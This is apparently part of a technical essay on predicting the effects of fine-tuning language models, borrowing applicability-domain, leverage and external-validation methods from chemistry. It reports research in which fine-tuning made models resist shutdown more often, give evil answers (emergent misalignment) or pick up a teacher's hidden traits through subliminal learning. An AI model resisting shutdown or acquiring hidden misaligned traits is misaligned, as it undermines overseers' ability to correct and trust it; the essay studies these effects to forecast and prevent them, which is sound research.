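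| Mechanistic interpretation, where possible | Why the structure causes the effect | Why the training causes the behaviour |

The existing predictors meet these principles unevenly. MDF has a mechanism, but its algorithm is not fully specified, because the user has to pick the multiplier α for each model and task. TuneAhead has a precise endpoint, the score on a fixed exam. It can report which descriptors raised or lowered a forecast, but that doesn't explain why training on such data has the effect it does.

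### Ranges, hulls, neighbours and density

The simplest domain is a list of ranges. The chemist notes the smallest and largest values of each descriptor among the molecules used for fitting, and a new molecule is inside the domain if all its values lie within those limits. For the boiling-point line, the domain would be five to eight carbon atoms.

A range check tests each descriptor separately, so it misses new combinations. If the past runs all had either small datasets with long responses or large datasets with short ones, a run with a large dataset and long responses would pass, although no past run resembled it. Range checks also become too strict when there are many descriptors. A new run from the same pool as 600 past runs has a 2 in 601 chance of falling outside their range on any one descriptor. With 24 independent descriptors, the chance of falling outside at least one range is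 about 8%, so the check would reject about one ordinary run in thirteen.

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the known cases. In two dimensions it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. It cuts off the empty corners that the ranges leave in, but it can still include a large empty area in the middle. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of data points on a circle, where the hull includes the whole disc even though its centre contains no data.

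Another approach is to measure the distance from the new case to its nearest known neighbours, often the nearest five, and set a limit. This works for data of any shape, but the chemist has to choose the type of distance, the number of neighbours and the limit. With a single neighbour, a case next to a lone outlier looks as safe as one surrounded by known cases.

Density measures deal with that problem. Kernel density estimation places a small hump on each known case and adds the humps up, so the total is high where there are many cases. Schultz and colleagues turn this into a score

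d = 1 − density(x) / (highest density at any known case)

which is 0 in the most crowded place and 1 where there are no known cases nearby. Their humps end at a fixed distance, so a case just beyond the edge gets the same score of 1 as one very far away.

All of these take little computation. *Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026) describes an open-source chemistry library that contains 11 ready-made domain checks. Choosing one is harder, since they can give different results for the same molecule.

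### Leverage

Chemists often use leverage for models that predict a number. Let X be a table with one row for each of the n known cases and one column for each of the p descriptors, plus a column of ones for the constant term. If x is the new case's row, written as a column, its leverage is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

The matrix XᵀX measures how much the descriptors vary across the known cases and how much they vary together. Its inverse gives a distance more weight in directions where the known cases hardly differ than in directions where they are widely spread.

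The leverages of the known cases always add up to p + 1, so their average is (p + 1)/n. The usual cutoff is three times the average:

h* = 3(p + 1)/n

The factor of three is a convention, and errors do not jump at that value.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of combinations. Suppose someone fits a predictor to 20 past runs with two descriptors, dataset size u and average response length v, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Larger datasets tended to have longer responses, with a correlation of 0.8. In this case the formula becomes

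h = 0.05 + (5u² − 8uv + 5v²)/36

and the cutoff is 3 × 3/20 = 0.45.

| New run | u | v | Plain distance from the average | Leverage | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Large dataset, long responses | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Large dataset, short responses | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.1 | 1.18 | No |

The last two runs are equally far from the average, and a range check would probably pass both. A leverage check would reject only the one that goes against the pattern of the past runs.

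For a straight-line model, leverage can also be used to calculate the typical error of a new prediction. If the outcomes contain random noise with standard deviation σ, that error is σ√(1 + h), where h is the leverage. This gives 1.08σ for the run with long responses and 1.47σ for the one with short responses. But the formula holds only if the straight line is still correct at the new point. On the boiling-point line, methane has a leverage of 6.3, well above the cutoff of 1.5. The formula gives a typical error of about 5 degrees, but the real error is 80 because the true curve bends. High leverage is a sign that nobody has tested the model there, but it can be a poor guide to how wrong the model will be.

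The number of carbon atoms is the only descriptor, so neopentane has a leverage of just 0.7, the same as pentane. The line still misses neopentane's boiling point by 28 degrees, and no domain measure can correct for a descriptor the chemist left out.

### A test on the blood–brain barrier

A Williams plot shows each compound as a point, with its leverage on the horizontal axis and its standardized residual on the vertical axis. The standardized residual is the true value minus the prediction, divided by the standard deviation of the residuals. A vertical line marks h*, and horizontal lines mark standardized residuals of +3 and −3. Compounds to the right of h* are unusual, but the model may still predict them well. The model predicts compounds above the upper line or below the lower one badly, even if they look ordinary.

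In *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data*, Tiwari, Mądra-Gackowska and colleagues (2026) used this plot for a model that predicts how well a drug enters the brain. The model predicts log BB, the logarithm of the ratio of the drug's concentration in the brain to its concentration in the blood. They fitted boosted decision trees, the same type of model as TuneAhead, to 740 compounds with 40 descriptors, which gives a cutoff of 3 × 41/740 = 0.166. They tested the model on 212 other compounds.

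| Test compounds | Number | R² | Typical error in log BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | 199 | 0.641 | 0.435 |
| Outside the domain | 13 | 0.164 | 0.960 |

An error of 0.435 means that the predicted ratio is off by a factor of 2.7, and an error of 0.960 means it is off by a factor of 9. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the boundary effectively marks where the model stops being reliable.

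However, the comparison is partly circular. Only nine of the 13 compounds had a leverage above the cutoff. Tiwari and colleagues placed the other four outside the domain because their residuals were larger than three standard deviations. Nobody can know a residual before measuring the compound, and putting the worst predictions outside the domain guarantees that the predictions there look bad.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well leverage alone identified the less accurate predictions. The test residuals have a standard deviation of 0.473, so the prediction for each of the four compounds was off by at least 3 × 0.473 = 1.42. Their squared errors add up to at least 8.1, out of a total of 12.0 for all 13. This leaves at most 3.9 for the nine compounds with high leverage, or a typical error of at most 0.66. The typical error for the 203 compounds with ordinary leverage is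 about 0.48. Using leverage to sort the compounds in advance would therefore have given two groups whose typical errors differed by a factor of at most 1.4, compared with 2.2 in the table. Even that difference is uncertain, because the high-leverage group has only nine compounds.

The model also predicted poorly for compounds that barely enter the brain. Its typical error was 0.759 for the 27 test compounds with a log BB below −1, and at least 14 of these were inside the domain. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such compounds. A descriptor check could miss this shortage because compounds with rare log BB values may still have ordinary structures.

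### How the measures compare

Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, tested domain measures on five public datasets, which cover house prices in Boston and California, the energy use of buildings, abalone shells and red wine rather than molecules. For each measure, they sorted the test cases from most to least familiar and counted how many they could accept before the average error exceeded a strict limit. A good measure puts the well-predicted cases first, which raises this count.

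| Measure | Average share accepted | Lowest and highest among the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ensemble of models | 62% | 48–75% |
| Leverage | 48% | 27–68% |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | 46% | 30–72% |
| Angle to the five nearest neighbours | 23% | 5–62% |

Disagreement within an ensemble, which estimates uncertainty from the predictions themselves, did best on average. Luque Ruiz and Gómez-Nieto cite the same result from an earlier comparison on the Ames test, which uses bacteria to detect chemicals that cause mutations. Among the measures that use only descriptors, leverage and neighbour distance have almost equal averages, but their results vary greatly between datasets. Leverage was the best measure overall for California house prices and one of the worst for the energy use of buildings. A developer therefore has to test a measure on past runs of the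 kind in question, even if it did well elsewhere.

Schultz and colleagues tested their density score on four materials datasets and one synthetic one, using four types of model on each. They called a prediction good if its error was smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean. In seven of the 20 combinations, the best-scoring cutoff accepted nearly every case, so it was useless as a yes-or-no check. The results were much better when they grouped cases of similar density and judged each group by its typical error. In 16 of the 20 combinations, the best cutoff then sorted every group correctly.

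The difference arises because any single error depends partly on luck, so even a poor model is sometimes right. Domain measures are therefore more useful to a regulator screening thousands of chemicals than to a developer planning one expensive run. A run inside the domain is a reasonable bet for the developer, but its forecast can still be badly wrong.

### The coordinates of a run

A description of a fine-tuning predictor's domain needs to specify at least the data, the base model, the training procedure and the behaviour being predicted. The right-hand column of the table below gives the tested range of TuneAhead's main version.

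| Coordinate | What to record | TuneAhead's main version |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Size, format, source, quality | Variants of public instruction datasets, 500 to 25,000 examples, up to 20% wrong labels |
| Base model | Family, size, version | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Training procedure | Optimizer, learning rate, batch size, LoRA rank or full fine-tuning | LoRA with AdamW (a variant of Adam), batches of 8, 16 or 32 |
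| Behaviour | Test prompts, system prompt, judge | Accuracy on the exam MMLU |

The table omits the learning rate because the paper gives inconsistent values for it. One appendix gives 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁵, while a breakdown of the test results lists 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁴. A developer who plans to train at 2 × 10⁻⁴ cannot tell whether that rate is within the tested range or about seven times its upper limit, which a stated domain should make clear.

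The applicability domain has to include the behaviour as a coordinate because a predictor can be good at one outcome and worse at another for the same runs. Luo and colleagues took the models they had already fine-tuned and measured them on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They fitted a new predictor to these scores using the same descriptors, and its typical error was 2.17 points, compared with 1.47 for the original predictor.

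TuneAhead does not include a leverage check, but its appendix contains enough to work out the cutoff. The 370 test runs are 28% of the total, which makes about 1,320 runs, and Luo and colleagues fitted the trees to 46% of them, or about 608. With 24 descriptors the cutoff is

h* = 3 × 25/608 ≈ 0.12

Three of the 24 are pairs of numbers, such as the average and spread of the gradient's size. Counting these separately gives 27 columns and a cutoff of 0.14. For a tree model, leverage only measures distance, because the error formula for linear models does not apply.

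A developer could compute the leverage of a planned run from these descriptors after the 100-step probe run. This would give some warning about unusual data, but no direct warning about a new optimizer or a switch to full fine-tuning. All 608 runs used LoRA, so a column that records LoRA as 1 and full fine-tuning as 0 would contain only ones. It would duplicate the column for the constant term, and XᵀX would have no inverse. The past runs therefore give no scale for measuring how far away full fine-tuning is, and the probe run's gradients might or might not look unusual. The developer has to check separately for changes in features that were the same in all the past runs, and treat any such change as outside the domain.

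A predictor's error also varies within its domain. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, TuneAhead's typical error was 2.03 points with batches of 8 and 1.27 with batches of 32. A developer who uses small batches should expect the larger error, regardless of the overall average.

### Why familiarity should predict accuracy

The case for trusting a predictor inside its domain rests on three premises:

1. Similar runs have similar outcomes.
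2. Runs with similar descriptors are similar in every respect that affects the outcome.
3. A predictor's error grows with the distance from the runs on which people built and tested it.

If all three hold, a developer can trust a forecast near the past runs and should doubt one far from them.

Every fitted predictor depends on the premise that similar runs have similar outcomes. This premise fails at activity cliffs, which can lie well inside the domain, but TuneAhead's low error on its test runs shows that it holds well enough to predict exam scores for one base model.

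Whether error grows with distance is an empirical question. The chemical and materials studies support the idea for averages over many cases. For fine-tuning, anyone with the data from TuneAhead could test it without training any models, by sorting the 370 test runs by leverage and comparing their errors. If the high-leverage runs had no larger errors than the rest, leverage would be the wrong measure for this predictor.

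The premise about descriptors is the weakest of the three, because subliminal learning is a counterexample to it for any predictor that uses only the text of the data.

### What text descriptors miss

In the version with lists of numbers, a student model can come to prefer cats by training on lists from a teacher model that was instructed to love cats. A second dataset from the same teacher without the instruction would match the first in size and response length and use almost the same vocabulary, so the two would sit at nearly the same point in any space of text descriptors. As with pentane and neopentane, a predictor that uses those descriptors would give the same forecast for both, and a domain check would pass both.

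Part of the missing information is where the data came from. Cloud and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2025, did not find it when the teacher and student had different base models, so the same list of numbers can be harmless for one model and change the preferences of another. They also proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The relevant descriptor is therefore how the data relates to the base model. A developer who knows which model wrote the data can easily record this, but nobody can work it out by reading the numbers.

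Even this is not enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the LoRA rank, which sets how many numbers LoRA trains. It also varied the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each conversation. The table shows some of its results for a teacher model that favored wolves. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before fine-tuning.

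| System prompt during fine-tuning | System prompt during the test | LoRA rank | Answers naming the wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | "You are Qwen…" | 2 | 1.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | "You are Qwen…" | 32 | 50.4% |
| "You are Qwen…" | "You are Qwen…" | 256 | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 32 | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 8 | 97.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 8 | 0.9% |

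The last two rows differ only in the system prompt during the test, and the rate falls from 97.9% to 0.9%. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and dolphins showed no effect at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues also found the effect in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

One study of number lists and small open models concludes that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. It also notes that OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably. Such fragility means that changes few developers would consider major can take a predictor outside its applicability domain. A predictor tested at rank 8 with one system prompt has not been shown to work at rank 64, or in a product that uses a different prompt.

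The choice of behaviours to test also matters. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student often picks up traits related to the teacher's along with the trait itself, and that these transfers form clusters. A test that measures only the teacher's trait would miss the related ones.

### Distance inside the model

One response is to look for better descriptors in the model's hidden states, as MDF does. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that distance between hidden states is related to a side effect.

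They worked with six base models and four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment: insecure code and bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. For each of 12 combinations, they ran the base model on the training prompts and averaged its hidden states at one layer to get a centre c. They then ran it on 822 test prompts from real users, all of which a malicious assistant could answer harmfully, and computed each prompt's distance from the centre:

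distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

Here a is the base model's hidden state at the end of the test prompt. When a and c point in the same direction, the cosine is 1, so the distance is 0.

After fine-tuning, a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were. Prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and score was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always scored higher. In the base models, before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the closer prompts were not simply more likely to draw evil answers from any model. The side effect was therefore stronger near the data that caused it, even though it can look as if it spreads everywhere.

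The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the noise in single answers. The figure also comes from the layer with the strongest correlation, which they could identify only after fine-tuning, although many other layers show the same pattern. In the three advice datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. The insecure-code dataset did not have this problem.

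A more basic limit for forecasting is that the distance only ranks prompts within one run. It indicates where misalignment will appear if the run causes any, but not whether the run will cause any or how much. Li and colleagues have found a good descriptor for the behaviour coordinate of the applicability domain, because the distance places the test prompts in relation to the data.

Some of their other results are relevant to comparing runs. They rewrote datasets in a different format while keeping the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code that gives the same advice. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. A descriptor of the data's topic would miss the change in format, but distance in the hidden states reflects it, since the datasets in code format lay much farther from the test prompts.

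They also measured the direction in which fine-tuning shifted each model towards misaligned answers. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. A developer who had tested that direction only on insecure code would have expected the rate to fall. So a descriptor can have its own applicability domain, and persona vectors need the same check before anyone uses them on a new kind of data.

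These results suggest that a developer could measure the distance between two runs by comparing the hidden states their datasets produce in the same base model, then apply the neighbour or density measures. Li and colleagues did not test this, and four datasets would be too few. Their distance also uses only the training prompts. Two sets of number lists, one from a cat-loving teacher and one from a neutral teacher, can have identical prompts, so the measure would have to include the responses to tell them apart.

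Even a distance that worked well would be limited to one base model. Another model's hidden states may have a different length, and even if the lengths match, the hundredth number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the hundredth in the other's. A developer who moves to a new base model can recompute the distances but would not know whether the old limit for an acceptable distance still applies.

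## External validation: testing a predictor on cases it could not have learned from

A developer has to measure a predictor's errors before saying where they are acceptable, and a badly designed test can make them look much smaller than they are. Chemists learned this in the early 2000s, when a check that many of them relied on turned out to be a poor measure of how well a model predicts the properties of new molecules.

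### Why chemists stopped trusting q²

Chemists often have only a few dozen measured compounds and are reluctant to set any aside for testing. Leave-one-out cross-validation lets them use every compound both for fitting and for testing. The chemist removes one compound, fits the model to the rest, predicts the removed compound, and repeats this for each compound in turn. The score is

q² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷ₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

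Here yᵢ is the measured effect of compound i, ŷ₍ᵢ₎ is the effect predicted for it by a model fitted without it, and ȳ is the average measured effect. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Many chemists took a q² above 0.5 as proof that a model could predict.

Golbraikh and Tropsha tested that assumption on several datasets in *Beware of q2!* (2002). Their models predicted each compound from its most similar neighbours, using a selection of the available descriptors. They compared each model's q² with its accuracy on a separate set of test compounds and found no correlation in any dataset. Although a low q² still suggested that a model would predict poorly, a high q² did not guarantee that it would predict well. They concluded that only external validation can establish that a model is reliable.

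The usual measure for external validation is the external R². It has the same form as q², but the sums run over the test compounds:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

The boiling-point line has a q² of 0.99 on the four unbranched alkanes used to fit it, but an external R² of about 0.2 on four branched alkanes with five or six carbon atoms. These are isopentane, neopentane, 2-methylpentane and 2,2-dimethylbutane, which boil at about 28, 10, 60 and 50 °C. The typical error on them is 17 degrees. Leaving out one unbranched alkane at a time could not have revealed this, because the line was always fitted to other unbranched alkanes.

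A high q² can also come from choosing among many descriptors. Suppose a researcher has 20 past runs and 50 descriptors that are just random numbers. There is about a 70% chance that at least one descriptor has a correlation of 0.5 or more with the outcome, positive or negative. If the researcher picks that descriptor using all 20 runs and only then leaves runs out to compute q², each left-out run has already influenced the choice.

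Outcome scrambling, which chemists call Y-randomization, tests for this kind of luck. The chemist shuffles the measured effects among the compounds and rebuilds the model, including the choice of descriptors. If the scrambled models score nearly as well as the real one, the real score is little evidence that the model learned anything. *QSBR Study of Bitter Taste of Peptides* used ten shuffles, which is a weak test because a model that had learned nothing would still beat all ten one time in eleven. With 99 shuffles, it would beat them all one time in a hundred.

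### Acceptance criteria, and a model that passes them while failing

Golbraikh and Tropsha also proposed numerical conditions for accepting a model. Chemists still use them, for example in *In silico design of novel dihydropteridone derivatives with oxadiazoles as potent inhibitors*, a 2025 study of possible breast cancer drugs. The table shows the main conditions and that study's results.

| Condition | Threshold | Result |
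|---|---|---|
| q² on the compounds used for fitting | Above 0.5 | 0.618 |
| Squared correlation between predictions and measurements on test compounds | Above 0.6 | 0.705 |
| Relative loss of fit if the line through these points must pass through zero | Below 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Slope of the line through zero | 0.85 to 1.15 | 1.00 |

*Beware of R2* (Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler, 2015) shows that a poor model can meet these conditions. In its constructed example, the predictions and measurements for the test compounds lie on a straight line through zero with a slope of 0.85. The squared correlation is 1 and the slope is acceptable, but the typical error is 1.3 on a scale where the measurements span only 2.5. The external R² is −1.28, which means that guessing the average measurement for every test compound would have given smaller errors. The squared correlation can be 1 despite these errors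 because it measures only how close the points are to some straight line, not how close the predictions are to the measurements.

Alexander and colleagues recommend an external R² above 0.6 and a typical error below a tenth of the range of outcomes. They accept a weaker standard if a chemist only needs to rank compounds. In their example of 154 ionic liquids, a model's predicted melting points had an external R² of 0.17 but a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true values. Similarly, a developer choosing the safer of two datasets needs only a correct ranking, but one who must keep the rate of a behaviour below 30% needs an accurate prediction of that rate.

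Chemists have also disagreed about what to divide the errors by. *Beware of Unreliable Q2!* (Todeschini, Ballabio and Grisoni, 2016) compared several versions of the formula, and only one met all its conditions. That version divides by the spread of outcomes among the compounds used for fitting, so the score does not depend on how varied the test compounds are.

### What to hold out

In a random split, the chemist picks the test compounds at random, so most of them have close relatives among the compounds used for fitting. A split by chemical family holds out all compounds that share a core structure, so the model has to predict a family it was not fitted on. A split by date fits the model on compounds measured before a chosen date and tests it on those measured later, which is closest to how people use a model in practice.

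The following table extends these splits to fine-tuning by analogy.

| Held out | Counterpart in chemistry | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single runs, picked at random | Single compounds | Error on more runs from the same pool |
| Whole datasets, with all their variants | A chemical family | Error on new data |
| Base models | A species of test animal | Error on a new model |
| Behaviours | A type of toxic effect | Error on a side effect missing from the past runs |
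| All runs after a date | Compounds measured after a date | Error in actual use |

Some predictors can't be tested on held-out behaviours. TuneAhead forecasts only one exam score, so there are no other behaviours to hold out. Chen and colleagues' formula uses how often each kind of misbehaviour increased in past runs, and that number doesn't exist for a new kind.

When the forecaster is a language model, the date of the test runs matters for another reason. The insecure-code result has been public since early 2025, so a model trained on later text may recall the effect of training on insecure code instead of predicting it. The test runs should therefore be newer than the forecaster's training data, or at least unpublished.

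Strict tests use up runs quickly. With 10 datasets and 5 base models, one run per combination gives 50 runs. Holding out 2 datasets and 1 model leaves 8 × 4 = 32 runs for fitting, and only 2 of the other 18 combine a new dataset with a new model. Some statisticians argue that with so few cases, setting any aside for testing is wasteful and cross-validation is better. A reasonable compromise is to leave out one whole dataset at a time, with all its variants, and to repeat the entire procedure in each round, including the choice of descriptors. Each run is then tested once, by a predictor fitted without any runs on the same dataset or its variants.

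### How near-duplicates hide error

An invented example shows what happens to a predictor's forecasts when runs on related datasets stay among the past runs it can copy. Each of four datasets has two versions that differ by a few examples. The predictor finds the past run whose responses are closest in average length and copies its outcome. The table gives the rate of a side effect, in percent, and two forecasts for the second version.

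| Dataset | Average response, in words | Rate, first version | Rate, second version | Forecast if all first versions are known | Forecast if the whole dataset is held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 62 | 60 | 10 |
| C | 120 | 22 | 20 | 22 | 60 |
| D | 170 | 40 | 38 | 40 | 22 |

When the first versions of each dataset are known, every forecast is within 2 points and the external R² is 0.99. When whole datasets are held out, the typical error is 41 points, compared with 25 points from guessing the average of the other three datasets. The predictor had learned to recognise the four datasets but not why their rates differ.

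Scrambling would not reveal the problem, because shuffling the rates gives the two versions of a dataset unrelated values. The scrambled predictor therefore fails, and the real one appears to have learned a real pattern.

### Three published tests

**Manipulating Data Features.** MDF's forecast depends on a multiplier, α. *From Data to Behavior* tries values from 0 to 8 and states that "we select the best result as our prediction". For the Reagan dataset, with the average taken over 32 examples, the forecast is 18.8% at α = 1, 21.4% at α = 2 and 3.2% at α = 3. The model started at 9.4%, so the choice of α determines whether MDF forecasts a rise or a fall. Fine-tuning raised the rate to 98.4%, but a developer using the method before training would not know that when choosing α.

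The paper does not define "best". It cannot always mean closest to the true outcome, because α = 0 leaves the model unchanged and so forecasts the starting rate, which was closer to the truth than the published forecast for New York and for both instruction datasets. If "best" means the highest rate, MDF can never forecast a fall, since α = 0 is always available. Either way, the paper gives no rule for choosing α that a developer could apply before fine-tuning.

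Even with this freedom, the external R² for the four preference datasets on Qwen3-14B is −1.17, compared with −1.40 for always predicting no change, though four cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The researchers also set small preference changes to zero, using a threshold that varies between models and tasks. In the control data, this hides small forecast changes, so a reader can't tell how close MDF came to a false alarm. A fairer test would choose α and the threshold on the panda and UK datasets, then keep both fixed for Reagan and New York.

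Luo and colleagues took more care with TuneAhead, choosing its 24 descriptors without looking at the test runs and keeping the tree settings fixed. The weakness is that they split the runs at random, although many of the datasets are samples from the same few public sources, such as Alpaca and Dolly. Two random samples of 25,000 from Alpaca's roughly 52,000 examples share about 12,000 of them.

The same dataset may also appear on both sides of the split. Luo and colleagues report trying three learning rates and three batch sizes on each dataset. If all nine runs are in the pool, and 46% of the pool is used for fitting, there is a 99% chance that the fitting set includes at least one of the other eight runs on a test run's dataset. However, they also report over 1,300 dataset versions, the same as the number of runs, so many versions may have had only one run.

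This means that TuneAhead's typical error of 1.47 points applies to new variants of familiar sources, though it doesn't show that TuneAhead merely recognises datasets. Holding out everything derived from Dolly would give a first estimate of the error on an unfamiliar source. It would also be useful to compare TuneAhead with a predictor that copies the score of the most similar past run, which the paper doesn't do. If that predictor also came within two points, the split would be too easy.

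TuneAhead's external R² of 0.99 needs similar caution because the scores it predicts vary so widely. The pool includes deliberately damaged datasets, and final exam scores range from about 20% to above 70%. The published errors and R² values imply a standard deviation of about 17 points. Even extending the early loss curve in a straight line reaches an R² of 0.81 on this pool, though only a third of those forecasts fall within three points. A developer comparing several clean datasets might see scores with a standard deviation of only 2 points, and TuneAhead's error of 1.47 points would then give an R² of 0.46.

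One method trains a model to forecast the effects of its own fine-tuning. It was tested on 50 held-out topics, which supplied the fine-tuning data in some tests, the test questions in others, and both in the rest. But all 100 topics were of the same kind, with slightly harmful advice on subjects such as careers, money and schooling. A forecaster that has learned that bad advice in one area leads to bad advice in the others will pass these tests without being able to predict anything else.

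The forecaster beat all the simple alternatives on a model with 4 billion weights, but on one with 0.5 billion it did worse than a baseline that ignored which dataset the model had been fine-tuned on. The fine-tuning data hardly affected the smaller model's answers, so there was almost nothing to predict.

One example comes from outside the kinds of data used to train the forecaster. Fine-tuning on answers that used old German names for places now in Poland, such as Danzig, led a model to name Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression. The forecaster predicted Belgium. A single case proves little, but the researchers could not build a larger test of this sort because they failed to reproduce truly surprising side effects in models of up to 14 billion weights.

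### Base rates

Even with a well-designed split, evaluators must decide what to compare the score with, and the choice matters. When Ye and colleagues compared machine-learning researchers with a frontier model, they originally planned to count only the behaviour each dataset was meant to induce. After the study, they found that all 64 datasets also induced at least one other behaviour, so they added a second count that accepts any induced behaviour.

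| Forecaster | Any induced behaviour | Intended behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always "resists shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| Frontier model | 86% | 57% |

The "resists shutdown" row follows from the published counts, since 43 of the 64 datasets made the model resist shutdown more often. Someone who gave that answer every time, without looking at the datasets, would have scored higher than the researchers on the lenient count. The researchers' lead over random guessing is also uncertain, at 13 points on the lenient count and 8 on the strict one, with 95% intervals about 14 points wide.

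The frontier model made 192 forecasts and missed the intended behaviour in 82. In 64 of those 82 it answered "resists shutdown", which the lenient count accepted 44 times. The lenient count also accepted 12 of the other 18. The model's lenient score of 86% should be compared with the best constant answer, which it beats by 19 points, rather than with chance, which it beats by 36. The strict count is more informative because each behaviour was the intended one for exactly eight datasets, so no constant answer can score above 12.5%. The model scored 57% on that count, which shows that it did learn something from reading the data.

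Fine-tuning in general may explain why resistance to shutdown is so common. Ye and colleagues suspect that training on almost any of these datasets makes the small model engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving a standard disclaimer. In a later release of the collection, they fine-tuned 40 models on random samples of ordinary training data. A dataset now counts only if its effect exceeds the average of those 40 by three standard deviations. This control addresses the problem that spoiled MDF's New York forecast.

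Variation between training runs limits how well any forecaster can score. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned again on 540 datasets from the later release, only 66% passed the same rule a second time. The measured rates barely changed (correlation 0.96), and most of the datasets that failed had small effects near the cutoff. A yes-or-no score counts these near misses as errors, so it is better to forecast the rate itself and compare the forecast with the average of several training runs.

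### What a convincing test would contain

Alexander and colleagues describe the ideal external test as using the model to make predictions about new molecules, then making and measuring those molecules. They say chemists rarely do this. The equivalent for fine-tuning is to publish forecasts for runs that nobody has done yet, and then do the runs.

Registering the forecasts in advance prevents researchers from choosing α, or the rule for a correct answer, after seeing the results. It also makes failures visible. Tropsha (2010) complained in lecture slides that modellers "publish successes only", so a reader who sees one good test can't know how many bad ones preceded it. The registration should include the forecast rates, the test prompts, the judge, every setting of the predictor, and the code that produced the forecasts. If a setting has to differ between models, the registration should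 include the rule for choosing it.

The base model should come from a family that played no part in developing the predictor, ideally one released after the researchers fixed its settings. The datasets should come from new sources and include some ordinary ones, to show how often the predictor raises a false alarm. The forecasts then have to beat several trivial baselines:

- no change from the base model
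- the average change for that behaviour in past runs
- the change that ordinary fine-tuning data causes in the new model
- the outcome of the most similar past run

Twenty independent datasets would be enough to detect a clear advantage. If the predictor were no better than the best baseline, it would come closer than the baseline to the true rate on 15 or more of the 20 datasets only about 2% of the time. A full run takes three GPU-hours in TuneAhead's setting, so three runs per dataset would take about 180 GPU-hours. Measuring the effect of ordinary data would take a few more runs.

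## Activity cliffs: when nearly identical datasets teach different behaviour

A predictor that has passed a strict external test can still fail badly on a run that closely resembles runs it predicted correctly. The new run and a past one may form an activity cliff, a pair of very similar cases with very different outcomes. Chemists have measured how much such pairs add to a model's errors.

### Cliffs between molecules

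Chemists picture a set of measured compounds as a landscape in which similar molecules lie close together and the height at each point is the strength of the molecule's effect. A QSAR model fits a surface through the known heights, which works well where the landscape is smooth. In a 2006 paper on why QSAR often disappoints, Gerald Maggiora blamed cliffs in the landscape, where similar molecules have very different effects. The chemist Hugo Kubinyi made the same point in a lecture slide that compared these landscapes to Bryce Canyon.

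To find cliffs, chemists need a rule for when two molecules count as similar. One strict rule is that they must form a matched molecular pair, meaning that they share a core and differ by a small change at one site. *Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction* (2023) counts a matched pair as a cliff if the two activities differ by a factor of at least 100. In its example from research on blood thinners, two compounds block factor Xa, an enzyme involved in clotting, and differ only in that one has a hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) where the other has a single hydrogen. The hydroxyl group makes the compound almost 1,000 times as potent.

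A looser rule compares the small substructures in two molecules. Their similarity is the number of substructures they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If the molecules have 20 distinct substructures in total and share 18, their similarity is 0.9.

The structure–activity landscape index combines the similarity with the difference in effect:

index(i, j) = |Aᵢ − Aⱼ| / (1 − similarity(i, j))

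Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the activities of the two molecules. The index is high when similar molecules have very different activities. It also depends on how the chemist measures similarity. If the number of carbon atoms is the only descriptor, pentane and neopentane have a similarity of 1, so the 26-degree difference between their boiling points gives an infinite index. Adding a descriptor for branching makes the index finite.

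### How much cliffs add to the error

In *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022) introduced MoleculeACE, a benchmark for this built from about 48,700 measurements on 30 drug targets. They treated two molecules as similar if at least one of three similarity measures was 0.9 or more, and a similar pair as a cliff if the potencies differed more than tenfold. They tested 24 prediction methods on every target. A software bug had mislabelled some pairs, so the figures below come from their 2023 correction, for which they retrained the models. Their conclusions did not change.

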